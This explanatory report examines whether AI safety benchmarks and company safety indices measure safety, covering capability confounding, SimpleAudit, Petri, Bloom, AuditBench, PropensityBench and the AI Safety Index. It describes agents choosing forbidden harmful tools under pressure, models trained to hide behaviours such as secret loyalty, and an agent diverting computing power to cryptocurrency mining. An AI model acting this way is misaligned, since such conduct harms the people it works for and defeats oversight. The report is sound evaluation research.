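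Adding more tests doesn't necessarily make a capability baseline broader. Sha and Zhao measure breadth by taking the share of variation that each principal component explains, squaring the shares, adding them up and dividing 1 by the total. For six tests, the result ranges from 1, if all six are copies of one test, to 6, if they are unrelated and have equal spread. The leaderboard's six tests give 1.7, because the first component explains 75.6% of the variation. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

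### Benchmarks that share a label

If safety benchmarks measure safety, scores on those meant to test the same behaviour should agree with each other more than with scores on capability tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored almost the same and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

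Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed with each other, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Within refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, many correlations were near or below zero. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others that shared their label. The pattern held when the researchers separately analysed models from before and after October 2024, so it isn't limited to the older models that Ren and colleagues used.

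Both studies report results for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Some of its questions can't be answered from the passage given, such as which of two people at a gym is strong. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). They suggest that recognizing such questions as unanswerable requires good reasoning. The earlier results don't quite fit this explanation. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of 0.77 for BBQ questions that supply enough information, but −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. Either way, BBQ accuracy is a doubtful measure of bias, and according to Desai and colleagues it is often the only bias measure that developers report for new commercial models.

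Scoring format explains some of the agreement too. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that they could predict the correlation between two benchmarks better from whether both used an AI judge than from whether both tested the same concept. Shared graders could explain part of this, and so could the difference between writing a free reply and choosing from a list. A capability baseline made only of multiple-choice tests may therefore look more distinct from a judge-scored safety benchmark than it is.

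Their analysis has no outside criterion and, as they acknowledge, doesn't control for general ability, which may affect every benchmark. It shows which benchmarks overlap, but not which ones would help predict harm. Low agreement among benchmarks with the same label doesn't prove that any of them is bad, because a concept such as bias may cover several unrelated behaviours.

In both studies, measures of refusal were distinct from capability. Jailbreak resistance had a weak negative correlation with capability in the 2024 study, and in the 2026 study OR-Bench clearly grouped with the other over-refusal benchmarks, not with any group of capability tests. But the SSP-Bench results showed that readiness to refuse harmless questions explains a good part of the differences in refusal scores. The safety tests that do best against a capability baseline may well do worst against a refusal baseline,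 so a composite needs to be tested against both.

### Removing capability by design

Researchers can also try to build a test in which capability makes no difference. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure what a model would do with dangerous abilities, whether or not it has them. It gives agents simulated tools and tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself.

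Each scenario offers a safe tool and a harmful tool that supposedly complete the same task. The instructions forbid the harmful one and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. Messages then put increasing pressure on the agent, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The score is based on how often the agent uses the harmful tool.

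Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time under pressure. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but left their functions and the warnings unchanged. Capability can't explain that increase, because the model was the same in both conditions. They also report that general capability is "largely decoupled" from the tendency to choose the harmful tool.

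The two tools aren't quite equal in difficulty. To use the safe tool, the agent may first have to collect information with other tools and enter it correctly, while the harmful tool needs no input. A weak agent could use the harmful tool because it can't work the safe one. The design greatly reduces the role of capability, but a check against a separate capability score is still worthwhile.

### When safety depends on competence

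Capability is sometimes part of what makes a model safe, but adjusting for it treats it as a nuisance variable. An agent has to understand a web page to notice that a stranger has planted an instruction in it. A model that gives medical advice will do less harm if it knows medicine. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but add that they could do more harm if malicious people used them.

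The third row of the R² table is such a case. The composite correlates with the criterion at 0.54, but entirely through capability, so it adds nothing to the prediction once capability is included. Models with higher composite scores still have fewer incidents. If they have fewer because they are more competent, the adjustment has removed a real difference in safety, much as adjusting for smoking removed part of education's effect in the breast cancer simulation.

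Whether it matters that general capability explains a safety score depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two models wants the one that will cause less harm, and it has no reason to discount safety that comes from capability, though it could save money by looking only at the capability score. A developer who claims that new safety training worked has to show an improvement beyond what greater capability would have brought anyway, so that claim should rest on the adjusted score. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with a third decision, where researchers should spend their time. They argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, researchers may do more good by working on problems that growth won't fix.

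Adjusting for capability can also remove the effects of things that merely accompany it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the capability factors extracted from benchmark results are often proxies for model size. The companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. If so, the adjustment would remove some of the effect of that training, and the safety score would appear to carry less information about safety than it does.

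An imperfect capability measure causes the opposite error, because it leaves some capability in the adjusted result. Suppose true capability correlates at 0.8 with a safety composite, 0.7 with freedom from incidents and 0.8 with a knowledge test, and nothing else links the three. Adjusting for true capability would reduce the correlation between the composite and freedom from incidents to zero, but adjusting for the knowledge test reduces it only to 0.32, the same as for the composite that added 0.064 to R². A gain of that size could therefore come entirely from skills the knowledge test doesn't measure.

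AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, 0.89, but answered only 30% of GPQA questions correctly in its developer's published results. Wang and colleagues also had a second AI judge count how often each model refused the harmful tasks, and this refusal rate correlated with AgentHarm safety at only 0.69. Different judges may explain some of the mismatch, and failed attempts may explain the rest. Counting refusals and failures separately would show which models are safe only because they can't do the task and might not be safe in a more capable version.

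## Controlled contrasts between models known to differ in safety

Researchers can check whether a model with ordinary safety training gets a higher safety score than an abliterated copy, which has had its refusal behaviour removed. The two versions should have about the same general knowledge and skill, so a large gap between their scores is hard to attribute to capability.

The researchers know which model should score lower before they calculate any scores, because they know how someone modified it. The comparison therefore isn't circular, and it doesn't require incident counts or an answer key.

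### How SimpleAudit works

A Norwegian public agency may have to choose between language models when there is no safety benchmark in Norwegian. NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets, has no safety component. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check a safety score in this situation and apply it to their own tool, SimpleAudit.

SimpleAudit uses three AI models in separate roles. The target is the model under test. The auditor plays a user, starting from a written scenario and probing the target over several turns. The judge reads the conversation and grades it from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The score is the average grade across a fixed set of scenarios, called a scenario pack, rescaled from 0 to 100.

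A model that gets the top grade of 4 on seven scenarios and the worst grade of 0 on one scores 87.5, which looks good despite the failure. SimpleAudit therefore also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, which is 12.5% here.

Gautam and colleagues set three requirements for a tool of this kind. The score must separate normal models from abliterated ones (responsiveness), depend more on the target than on the auditor or the judge (target sensitivity), and stabilize over repeated runs of the same test (reproducibility).

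The SimpleAudit tests targeted Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in a normal and an abliterated version. The auditors and judges were also Qwen3.5 models, at least as large as the target and up to 122 billion parameters. Each combination of models ran ten times on a pack of eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law.

### Separating the pairs

The measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the normal model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the abliterated one. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means that every normal run scores higher than every abliterated run. Ten runs of each version make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.98 means that the normal model scored higher in 98 of them, counting ties as half.

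With the two largest auditors and judges, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 across the three target sizes. The 0.89 has a wide interval (0.71 to 1.00), but most other values were above 0.95.

SimpleAudit clearly responds to something that differs between the two versions. But the evidence is narrower than the number of runs suggests, because all the runs come from three pairs of models in one family. The intervals cover only how much the results might change if the same models ran again, so they don't show how much the results might differ for another pair. A score that reacted to arbitrary differences between models would rank the normal version first in all three pairs one time in eight.

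AUROC also depends on the auditor's strength. With the 35-billion judge, replacing the 35-billion auditor with the 122-billion one lowered AUROC from 0.97 to 0.89 for the smallest target and from 0.995 to 0.905 for the middle one. Gautam and colleagues explain that the stronger auditor makes the normal model fail more often, while the abliterated model already scores near the bottom of the scale. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences among the normal models almost disappeared. An agency that wants to compare reasonably safe models could therefore get a less useful score by using a stronger auditor.

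### How much depends on the target

To test the second requirement, Gautam and colleagues split the variation in scores between the target, the auditor, the judge and an unexplained remainder. They report a partial share for each factor:

partial share = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The shares were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They add up to 1.05 because each share leaves the other two factors out of its denominator. If the unexplained variation is 100 units, the shares correspond to about 108 units for the target, 39 for the auditor and 33 for the judge. The target therefore accounts for a little under 40% of all the variation, and the auditor and judge together for about a quarter. This conversion is the report's own and is approximate, because the researchers did not run every combination of models.

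The target's lead is smaller among the normal models alone, which are the ones a buyer will usually be choosing between. The partial shares there were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69. By the same conversion, the auditor and judge together account for nearly as much variation as the target.

Some of the judge's influence should cancel out when one judge grades both candidates, since a strict judge lowers both scores. But a poor judge can miss serious failures. The smallest judge gave a pass or a low severity to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The two largest local judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 contradicted its own grades in this way 4% of the time.

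A large share for the target doesn't show that the score measures safety, either. The three normal models differ in size, so the 0.86 could partly reflect capability. Any test on which larger models do better could meet this requirement.

### The stability result

For the third requirement, Gautam and colleagues took subsets of the ten runs and measured how far each subset's average score on a scenario was from the average of all ten. For normal models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. They conclude that ten runs bring the score to within about one point.

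The problem is that the nine runs are part of the ten. If no run appears twice in a subset, the nine-run average leaves out one run, and its gap to the ten-run average is one ninth of the omitted run's gap. This holds for any ten numbers, so the typical gap must shrink ninefold between one run and nine, from 8.3 to 0.92.

More generally, the gap between a subset of k runs and the full ten is proportional to √(1/k − 1/10), so it reaches zero at ten runs however noisy the scores are. The appendix doesn't specify whether a subset could include the same run twice. If it could, the gap would have shrunk only about threefold, to 2.8 points, so the reported gap of 0.9 points fits subsets without repeats.

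A better test would compare the average with ten fresh runs. The gap would then be proportional to √(1/k + 1/10), with a plus sign in place of the minus. The table gives the report's own calculation for both cases, which starts from the reported 8.3 points and assumes independent runs with a roughly bell-shaped spread.

| Runs averaged | Gap to ten runs that include them | Gap to ten fresh runs |
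|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.9 |

The nine-run gap would be about 4 points, more than four times the published figure. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, argue that the way researchers implement a validity audit can determine its conclusion without anyone noticing. They discuss audits that deliberately make small changes to a benchmark, but the choice of reference runs has a similar effect here.

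The 4 points apply to a single scenario, and an average over a whole pack should be steadier. Gautam and colleagues later compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on a pack of 36 Norwegian scenarios. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 6.0 points higher than Gemma 3, and each model's score had a standard deviation of about 5 points across runs. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is √(5²/10 + 5²/10), or 2.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

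Ten runs therefore seem to be enough for that comparison, although the stability curve doesn't show this. They are probably too few for some comparisons within categories. In a separate experiment with a different judge, Gemma's scores on the four Norwegian categories had standard deviations of 9 to 15 points. If both models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their difference over ten runs each is 4.5 points, almost as large as Borealis's 5.0-point lead on the safety scenarios.

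### The same chain applied to Petri

Gautam and colleagues also applied the three requirements to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which instead looks for unexpected behaviour in a model. It also has an auditor and a judge, but the judge grades each conversation on dozens of separate dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic warns that these scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, but says that differences between models are generally informative.

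The test used the version of Petri described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), with its 38 default dimensions, on the same scenarios and local models. One dimension, "concerning", met all three requirements. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 for every target size with every reliable auditor and judge. From this, Gautam and colleagues conclude that the chain admits Petri.

That claim is weaker than it sounds, because it holds if only one of 38 dimensions passes. Chance can't plausibly explain such consistent separation, but a buyer would still have to choose a dimension before seeing how the candidates scored on it.

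The failures are more informative. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended mainly on the target, whose partial share was about 0.5, yet AUROC was 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three sizes. Gautam and colleagues attribute this influence to capability, which confirms that the second requirement is not enough without the first. For "admirable", the judge's share was 0.26 and the target's was 0.20, so the data don't show that the target mattered most. Thirteen dimensions registered nothing in these scenarios.

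The chain can reject a score, but it also accepts some odd ones, such as "Needs attention", which passed all three requirements. Anthropic included dimensions like this as distractors, so that the judge could record a vague worry without marking the conversation as misaligned.

Petri's stability figures have the same flaw as SimpleAudit's. For "concerning", the gap on a ten-point scale fell from 0.38 to 0.04 for normal models and from 0.62 to 0.07 for abliterated ones, again about ninefold. The figures for the least stable dimension, "input hallucination", fell only about fourfold. The formula doesn't predict that, so those figures may summarise the runs in some other way.

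### A refusal detector would pass too

A simple program that counts phrases such as "I can't help with that" in the target's replies would very likely separate the normal models from the abliterated ones, because abliteration removed the refusals. The program has no judge, so none of the variation in its results could come from one, but the auditor might still affect them, since a persistent auditor could get a normal model to stop refusing.

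The program would easily pass the stability test. Even scores drawn at random between 0 and 100 would have a gap of about 24 points with one run and less than 3 points with nine runs.

On this evidence, SimpleAudit could be little more than an expensive way to measure the refusal rate, a baseline that has already matched or beaten more elaborate scores. Its judge grades severity on five levels, so it may well measure more than refusals. But AUROC was already at or close to 1 in most of the tests, which leaves almost no room for SimpleAudit to outperform a refusal detector on this contrast.

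Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast covers differences in refusal training, not all unsafe behaviour. They suggest testing the chain on "deliberately degenerate scoring instruments" to see whether it rejects them. A refusal detector would be a good first instrument to try, and it could run on the transcripts they have already published.

Ruling out the refusal detector requires contrasts where it and a good safety score should give different results. The table shows the expected change in each score for four alterations to a model.

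| Alteration | Good safety score | Refusal detector | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing harmful requests | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Starts refusing harmless requests too | Does not rise | Rises | Little change |
| Gains a harmful habit unrelated to refusal | Falls | No change | No change |
| Becomes more capable but no safer | Little change | Little change | Rises |

The second alteration is probably the easiest to make, since an instruction to decline anything that sounds sensitive might be enough. SimpleAudit's validation has so far included only the first alteration.

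*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) generates test conversations for a behaviour that the researcher specifies. To test it, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to show one of ten quirks, such as forming emotional bonds with users, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. The judge did not see the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions on nine of the ten quirks.

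The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect. Without that check, a reader could easily have blamed the score. Gupta and colleagues also graded 40 transcripts by hand, and their best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human grades. This is useful separate evidence, although they had refined their prompts partly around that judge's mistakes.

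*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides harder versions of the third contrast. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalty, and was trained not to admit to it when asked. Separate tests confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more than the original model did. Yet an AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour only about 37% of the time. It found flattery easily, but secret loyalty often never came up in conversation. If a composite score failed to separate such a model from the original, the composite's scenarios might never have triggered the behaviour, which would still be a gap in its coverage.

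The fourth contrast is hard to isolate because a larger model usually has different safety training as well. This contrast matters for SimpleAudit because the tool's scores rise steeply with model size. On four Norwegian packs, the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters averaged 23, 42 and 60. The larger models may be safer, or they may just be better at Norwegian. All three scored higher on English packs, and the gap between the two languages shrank with size, which fits the language explanation. But Gemma 3 models scored higher on the Norwegian packs than on the English ones, so language skill can't fully explain the scores.

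### From the contrast to a deployment

A score that passes all four contrasts might still be wrong for a particular use. The chain used by Gautam and colleagues shows that a score responds to how the target behaves, but they state that it does not establish validity for a deployment. Local experts still have to judge whether the scenarios cover the harms that matter to them.

In their comparison at 27 billion parameters, Borealis had a higher score than Gemma 3 (43.7 against 37.6) and a lower critical rate (15.3% against 22.8%). But on the language scenarios, its critical rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's. The chain doesn't settle how much weight an agency should give those scenarios, or whether a score of 43.7 is good enough to offer either model to the public.

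Later scenarios can also test behaviour that the original contrast did not cover. Simula, the Norwegian research organisation behind SimpleAudit, describes a later round of tests on 21 models that included two sets of scenarios built around confident false claims. A model can accept a false claim even when the user requests nothing it should refuse, so scores on these scenarios need their own contrast, such as one between a normal model and a version trained to agree with whatever the user asserts.

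## Outcomes in deployment and company safety indices

People who consult a safety score usually want to know whether a higher score means less harm once a model is in use. To check this, researchers need outcomes recorded outside a test. Comparing a normal model with an altered copy isn't enough, because that comparison takes place inside one. A score for AI agents shows how to set up such a check, although it measures the agents' quality rather than their safety.

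### Predicting popularity

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, scored 50 agents, including coding assistants and tools that browse the web. Their composite has four factors:

| Factor | Weight | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 35% | Average of an agent's published scores on up to five tests |
| Adoption | 25% | GitHub stars, package downloads, installs in the VS Code editor |
| Sentiment | 20% | Tone of online comments |
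| Ecosystem | 20% | Contributors, share of issues closed, time since last update, VS Code rating |

Programmers share code on GitHub, where they can star a project to bookmark or endorse it. Gao and colleagues wanted to test their score against the number of stars, but stars are one of the score's inputs, and its ecosystem factor uses other GitHub data. They therefore dropped the factor that includes stars and the ecosystem factor, and kept benchmarks and sentiment in their original proportions, 64% to 36%.

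Across the 35 agents with public GitHub repositories, this sub-composite had a rank correlation of 0.52 with stars and a correlation of 0.49 with the number of questions about the agent on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. Its correlation of 0.44 with VS Code installs is less informative because 24 of the 35 agents have no installs.

Dropping the shared factors follows the OECD handbook's advice, but the separation isn't complete. The sentiment factor draws on 15,000 online texts, including 567 from Stack Overflow and 258 from GitHub's discussion pages. These make up only 5.5% of the texts, so they probably don't explain much of the result. They could even weaken it, since programmers often post questions when something has gone wrong. Rerunning the test without them would show how much they affect the result.

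The treatment of missing benchmarks may matter more. An agent with no published benchmark score gets 0.5, so only sentiment distinguishes it from other agents without one. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect whether anyone has benchmarked an agent, which is more likely if the agent is well known.

The test also provides little evidence about the score Gao and colleagues publish, because they left out the two factors that make up 45% of the score's weight. They acknowledge this and suggest testing the full composite against a survey of developers' preferences.

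Even for the sub-composite, the gain over a simpler baseline is uncertain. Benchmarks alone correlated with stars at 0.40 and sentiment alone at 0.31. With 35 agents, the 95% interval around the sub-composite's correlation of 0.52 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, and Gao and colleagues don't test whether the improvement over 0.40 could be due to chance.

A much higher correlation in the same paper is circular, because it compares the benchmark factor with one of the five tests that the factor averages. That test is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well agents fix software bugs. Across the 11 agents with published results on it, the factor has a rank correlation of 0.95 with those results. If none of the 11 had results on another test, the factor would be the SWE-bench score divided by 100, and the correlation would be exactly 1. The correlation is slightly lower because some agents have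 other results too. Cline, for example, scores 38% on SWE-bench but 0.565 on the factor.

The full composite correlates with SWE-bench at 0.03, and removing the benchmark factor lowers this to −0.33. The overlap between that factor and SWE-bench would tend to produce such a drop on its own, so the drop is weak evidence for Gao and colleagues' view that the factor is essential. The 0.03 is more informative because it is so low despite the overlap. It is low largely because closed products such as OpenAI Codex, which ranks second of the 11 on SWE-bench, get zero for adoption when there is no public data to count.

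### From a benchmark result to a claim about use

Popularity is a poor guide to harm, so a safety score needs to be checked against a different outcome. In medicine, the obvious one is a model's performance in clinical work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Alaa and colleagues from the same year that found a poor correlation between models' benchmark results and their performance in real clinical scenarios.

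Chen and colleagues reviewed 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. A language model gave each benchmark provisional marks based on its papers and documentation, and three researchers corrected them. Of the 56 benchmarks, 25 (45%) leave safety and fairness out of their design, and 28 follow no formal medical standard, such as the international classification of diseases. Chen and colleagues attribute these gaps to a preference for convenient material like exam questions. The marks depend on what developers documented, so a benchmark with a low mark could still predict clinical performance, but developers often haven't given users a reason to expect that.

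Good evidence about a benchmark and good evidence about a deployment may not together support a conclusion about harm. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that the end point of one study has to match the starting point of the next, and lists five things to compare: the system, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period.

In one of his examples, one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a tool that searches for cases itself. If the tool misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the draft, a fifth of the reviewed memos will contain a serious error even though both findings are true. A law firm might wrongly conclude from the two studies that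 its reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study measured whether the tool finds the right cases.

Reynolds also describes studies that match on all five points and still give a wrong answer when combined. In an invented safety example, one study measures how many harmful drafts each of two models produces, and another finds that human reviewers catch 86% of the harmful drafts from the two models combined.

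| Model | Harmful drafts per 10,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Predicted to remain, at 86% | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 50% | 1.4 | 5 |
| Q | 40 | 95% | 5.6 | 2 |

Model Q is safer than model P after review, even though P makes fewer mistakes, because P's mistakes are harder to spot. The combined prediction still ranks P as safer because it uses the average catch rate for both models. That average is correct, but the prediction requires a separate rate for each model.

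A company can avoid this problem by measuring harm directly in its own deployment. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local evidence takes the place of the benchmark without confirming it. A company that runs only one model and records few incidents has good grounds for keeping that model, but it has learned almost nothing about whether the composite score predicts incidents, because it has incident data for only one score. Testing the composite would require incident rates for several models with different scores, under comparable conditions.

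### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

Company indices are further removed from harm in use because they grade a developer rather than one of its models. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

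| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Highest and lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ to F |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B− to F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable risk thresholds | B− to F |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI | D+ to F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Whistleblower policy | B to F |
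| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of system prompts | B+ to D− |

Thirty-five of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition, which makes it easier to follow a company over time. The institute chose indicators for which public evidence could show meaningful differences between companies. It doesn't grade how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, for instance, because they rarely disclose it.

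The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and admits that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in the domains that matched their expertise. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and each expert chose how to weight the indicators within a domain. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the experts agreed.

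Some of the evidence also needs careful reading. The sheet given to the experts lists an average of 0.87 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on HELM Safety, the five-benchmark leaderboard, and an accuracy of 0.00 on BBQ, its social-bias benchmark. The 0.87 is the average of the other four benchmarks, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. A zero more likely reflects an answer-formatting problem than extreme bias, so leaving it out may be right, but the sheet includes no explanation for the choice.

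### Could incidents test the index?

If the index tracks safety, companies with higher grades should cause less harm for a given amount of use. Incidents that came to light in 2026 seem like a natural way to test this, except for those in the evidence sheets, which the experts already took into account.

One of the two new indicators covers major incidents and how the company responded. With equal weights throughout, it would make up 1/54 of the overall score, about 2%. The experts seem to have given it much more weight. Google DeepMind and xAI have the same averages on HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, and xAI did better on a fourth set of benchmarks. Yet Google DeepMind got a C for current harms and xAI got an F. The two companies differ on other indicators in the domain, such as watermarking, but the experts' criticism of xAI centred on reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised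 images of people, including minors.

Correlating the grades with these incidents would therefore involve criterion contamination. Dropping the current-harms domain would remove some of it, but an expert who knows about a scandal may also mark the company down on governance. Judging by the published grades, dropping the domain would also leave xAI roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are now ahead of it.

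A cleaner test would count only incidents that became public after the experts finished grading. June 3 is too early a starting point because that cut-off applied only to the evidence sheets, and the experts could have read later news. An older incident that a company revealed after grading could still count if no expert had heard of it, but it would test whether the grades reflected the company's safety at the time, not whether they predict future harm. The people who classify the incidents should also not know the grades.

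Differences in exposure also make incident counts hard to compare. Suppose one company has 12 incidents and 600 million users, while another has 3 incidents and 50 million users. The first has more incidents but a lower rate, at 2 per 100 million users compared with 6. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, because an agent that runs for hours with access to a company's files has more opportunity to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question. Companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral also release the weights of their leading models, so other people can run copies that the companies can't monitor.

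Raw incident counts from the evidence sheets are close to meaningless without rules for what qualifies and how severe it is, because the cases differ so much in kind. The entry for OpenAI, which came second overall, describes five cases of deaths or violence in which its chatbot allegedly played a part. The entry for Mistral, which came last, describes one incident, in which hackers stole its source code. Counts alone would make the index appear to rank these two companies in the wrong order.

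Differences in disclosure also distort incident counts. If one company discloses 80% of its 20 incidents and another discloses 25% of its 40, the public sees 16 from the first and 10 from the second, so the company with twice as many incidents looks safer. Some companies do disclose incidents voluntarily. Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool for espionage, and Alibaba's researchers described in a paper how one of their agents had diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training.

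The index also has an indicator for reporting serious incidents to governments and peers, so openness can raise both a company's grade and its incident count. This bias makes the index look less accurate. The experts' knowledge of past incidents has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Court records and regulators' findings depend less on a company's openness, although they over-represent harms that lead to lawsuits and countries where people often sue.

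Even with perfect incident data, the sample of companies would be small. With nine companies, a rank correlation must reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with eight, about 0.74. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine companies would find a significant result only about one time in four. Detecting it reliably would take about 30 companies, similar to the number of cases needed for the agent-safety audit. Repeating the test with each new edition would help less than it seems to, since most of the companies would be the same.

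The index's own data show how fragile such a correlation can be. Across the eight companies with HELM Safety averages (Meta has none), the rank correlation between those averages and the overall scores is 0.66. That isn't statistically significant, even though HELM Safety is one of the inputs to the overall scores. Including Google's zero on BBQ in its average would lower the correlation to 0.50.

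Past incidents would also be a strong baseline. A company with many users and a weak record last year will probably have more incidents this year, and anyone can predict this without an expert panel. The grades would need to improve on that prediction to show incremental validity.

Another problem with Reynolds's five points is that the grades and the incidents often concern different things. OpenAI's benchmark results are for GPT-5.5, while the lawsuits concern earlier versions of ChatGPT. The existential-safety domain concerns future systems that could match or exceed human abilities, and no incident record covers those yet. Neither a zero nor a high correlation between this domain's grades and today's incidents would show whether the grades were right or whether a company could control such a system.

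### Stating what companies ought to do

A defender of the index could reply that it doesn't need to predict incidents because it is normative, meaning that it sets out what companies ought to do and records whether they do it. On this view, a company should protect whistleblowers even if nobody can find a link between whistleblower policies and harm across nine companies. Several indicators fit this description well. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

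This is a reasonable defence, and it changes how the index should be tested. Readers of a normative index need to know whether its facts are right, whether other experts would give similar grades and whether its standards are worth holding companies to. The institute publishes its evidence, which helps readers check the facts, but they cannot check whether experts agree because the grades are confidential.

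The defence also limits how people can use the grades. If the index needn't predict harm, a government department can't cite Anthropic's C+ and Meta's D+ as evidence that Anthropic's products carry less risk, only that the experts thought Anthropic came closer to their standards. The institute sometimes claims more than that. It describes the current-harms domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". The overall score averages this domain with five others that mostly concern commitments and processes, so reporting the current-harms domain separately would make it easier to see which kind of claim a grade supports.

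Many of the standards also rest on predictions. People support outside testing before release mainly because they expect it to catch dangerous flaws. Researchers could test such practices one at a time, for example by counting the serious flaws that outside testers find and the developer had missed. That would be more feasible than correlating nine overall grades with incidents. Other standards, such as telling users whether their conversations train the model, are easier to defend without any prediction.

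In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani designed the AI Pluralism Index to measure how far the people affected by AI can shape its goals, data, safeguards and use. The index averages four equally weighted parts: participation in governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Mushkani calls its scope normative and says that it doesn't measure risk directly.

This index does not penalise companies for disclosing incidents, and it gives them credit for publishing an analysis of what went wrong. This makes sense for an index that aims to encourage accountability. It also gives companies with more incidents more opportunities to earn credit, so a positive correlation between index scores and incident counts would be unsurprising and would not count against the index.

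Mushkani proposes to validate the Pluralism Index by comparing its parts with outside measures, such as company transparency indices, which should correlate with it but not overlap completely. The conference paper gives no values for these correlations. They would need careful interpretation, because two transparency indices may score the same company documents, and the Pluralism Index also uses some outside evaluations as evidence.

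Missing evidence is a bigger problem for the published scores. OpenAI scores 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic 0.20, but these figures average only the indicators for which Mushkani found evidence, about 40% for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. The method also defines a lower bound that counts every unknown indicator as 0 and an upper bound that counts it as 1. If coverage is similar across the four parts of the index, OpenAI's range is about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap so much that the order of the two companies is uncertain even under the index's own method. The AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic above OpenAI, but the two results don't contradict each other because the indices assess companies on different criteria.

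For procurement and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends that buyers set a minimum for the lower-bound score and also use separate safety evaluations. A buyer can justify such a minimum as a condition of doing business, for instance because every supplier should offer a way to complain and get a response. But the buyer would need incident data to determine whether suppliers that meet the minimum cause fewer incidents.
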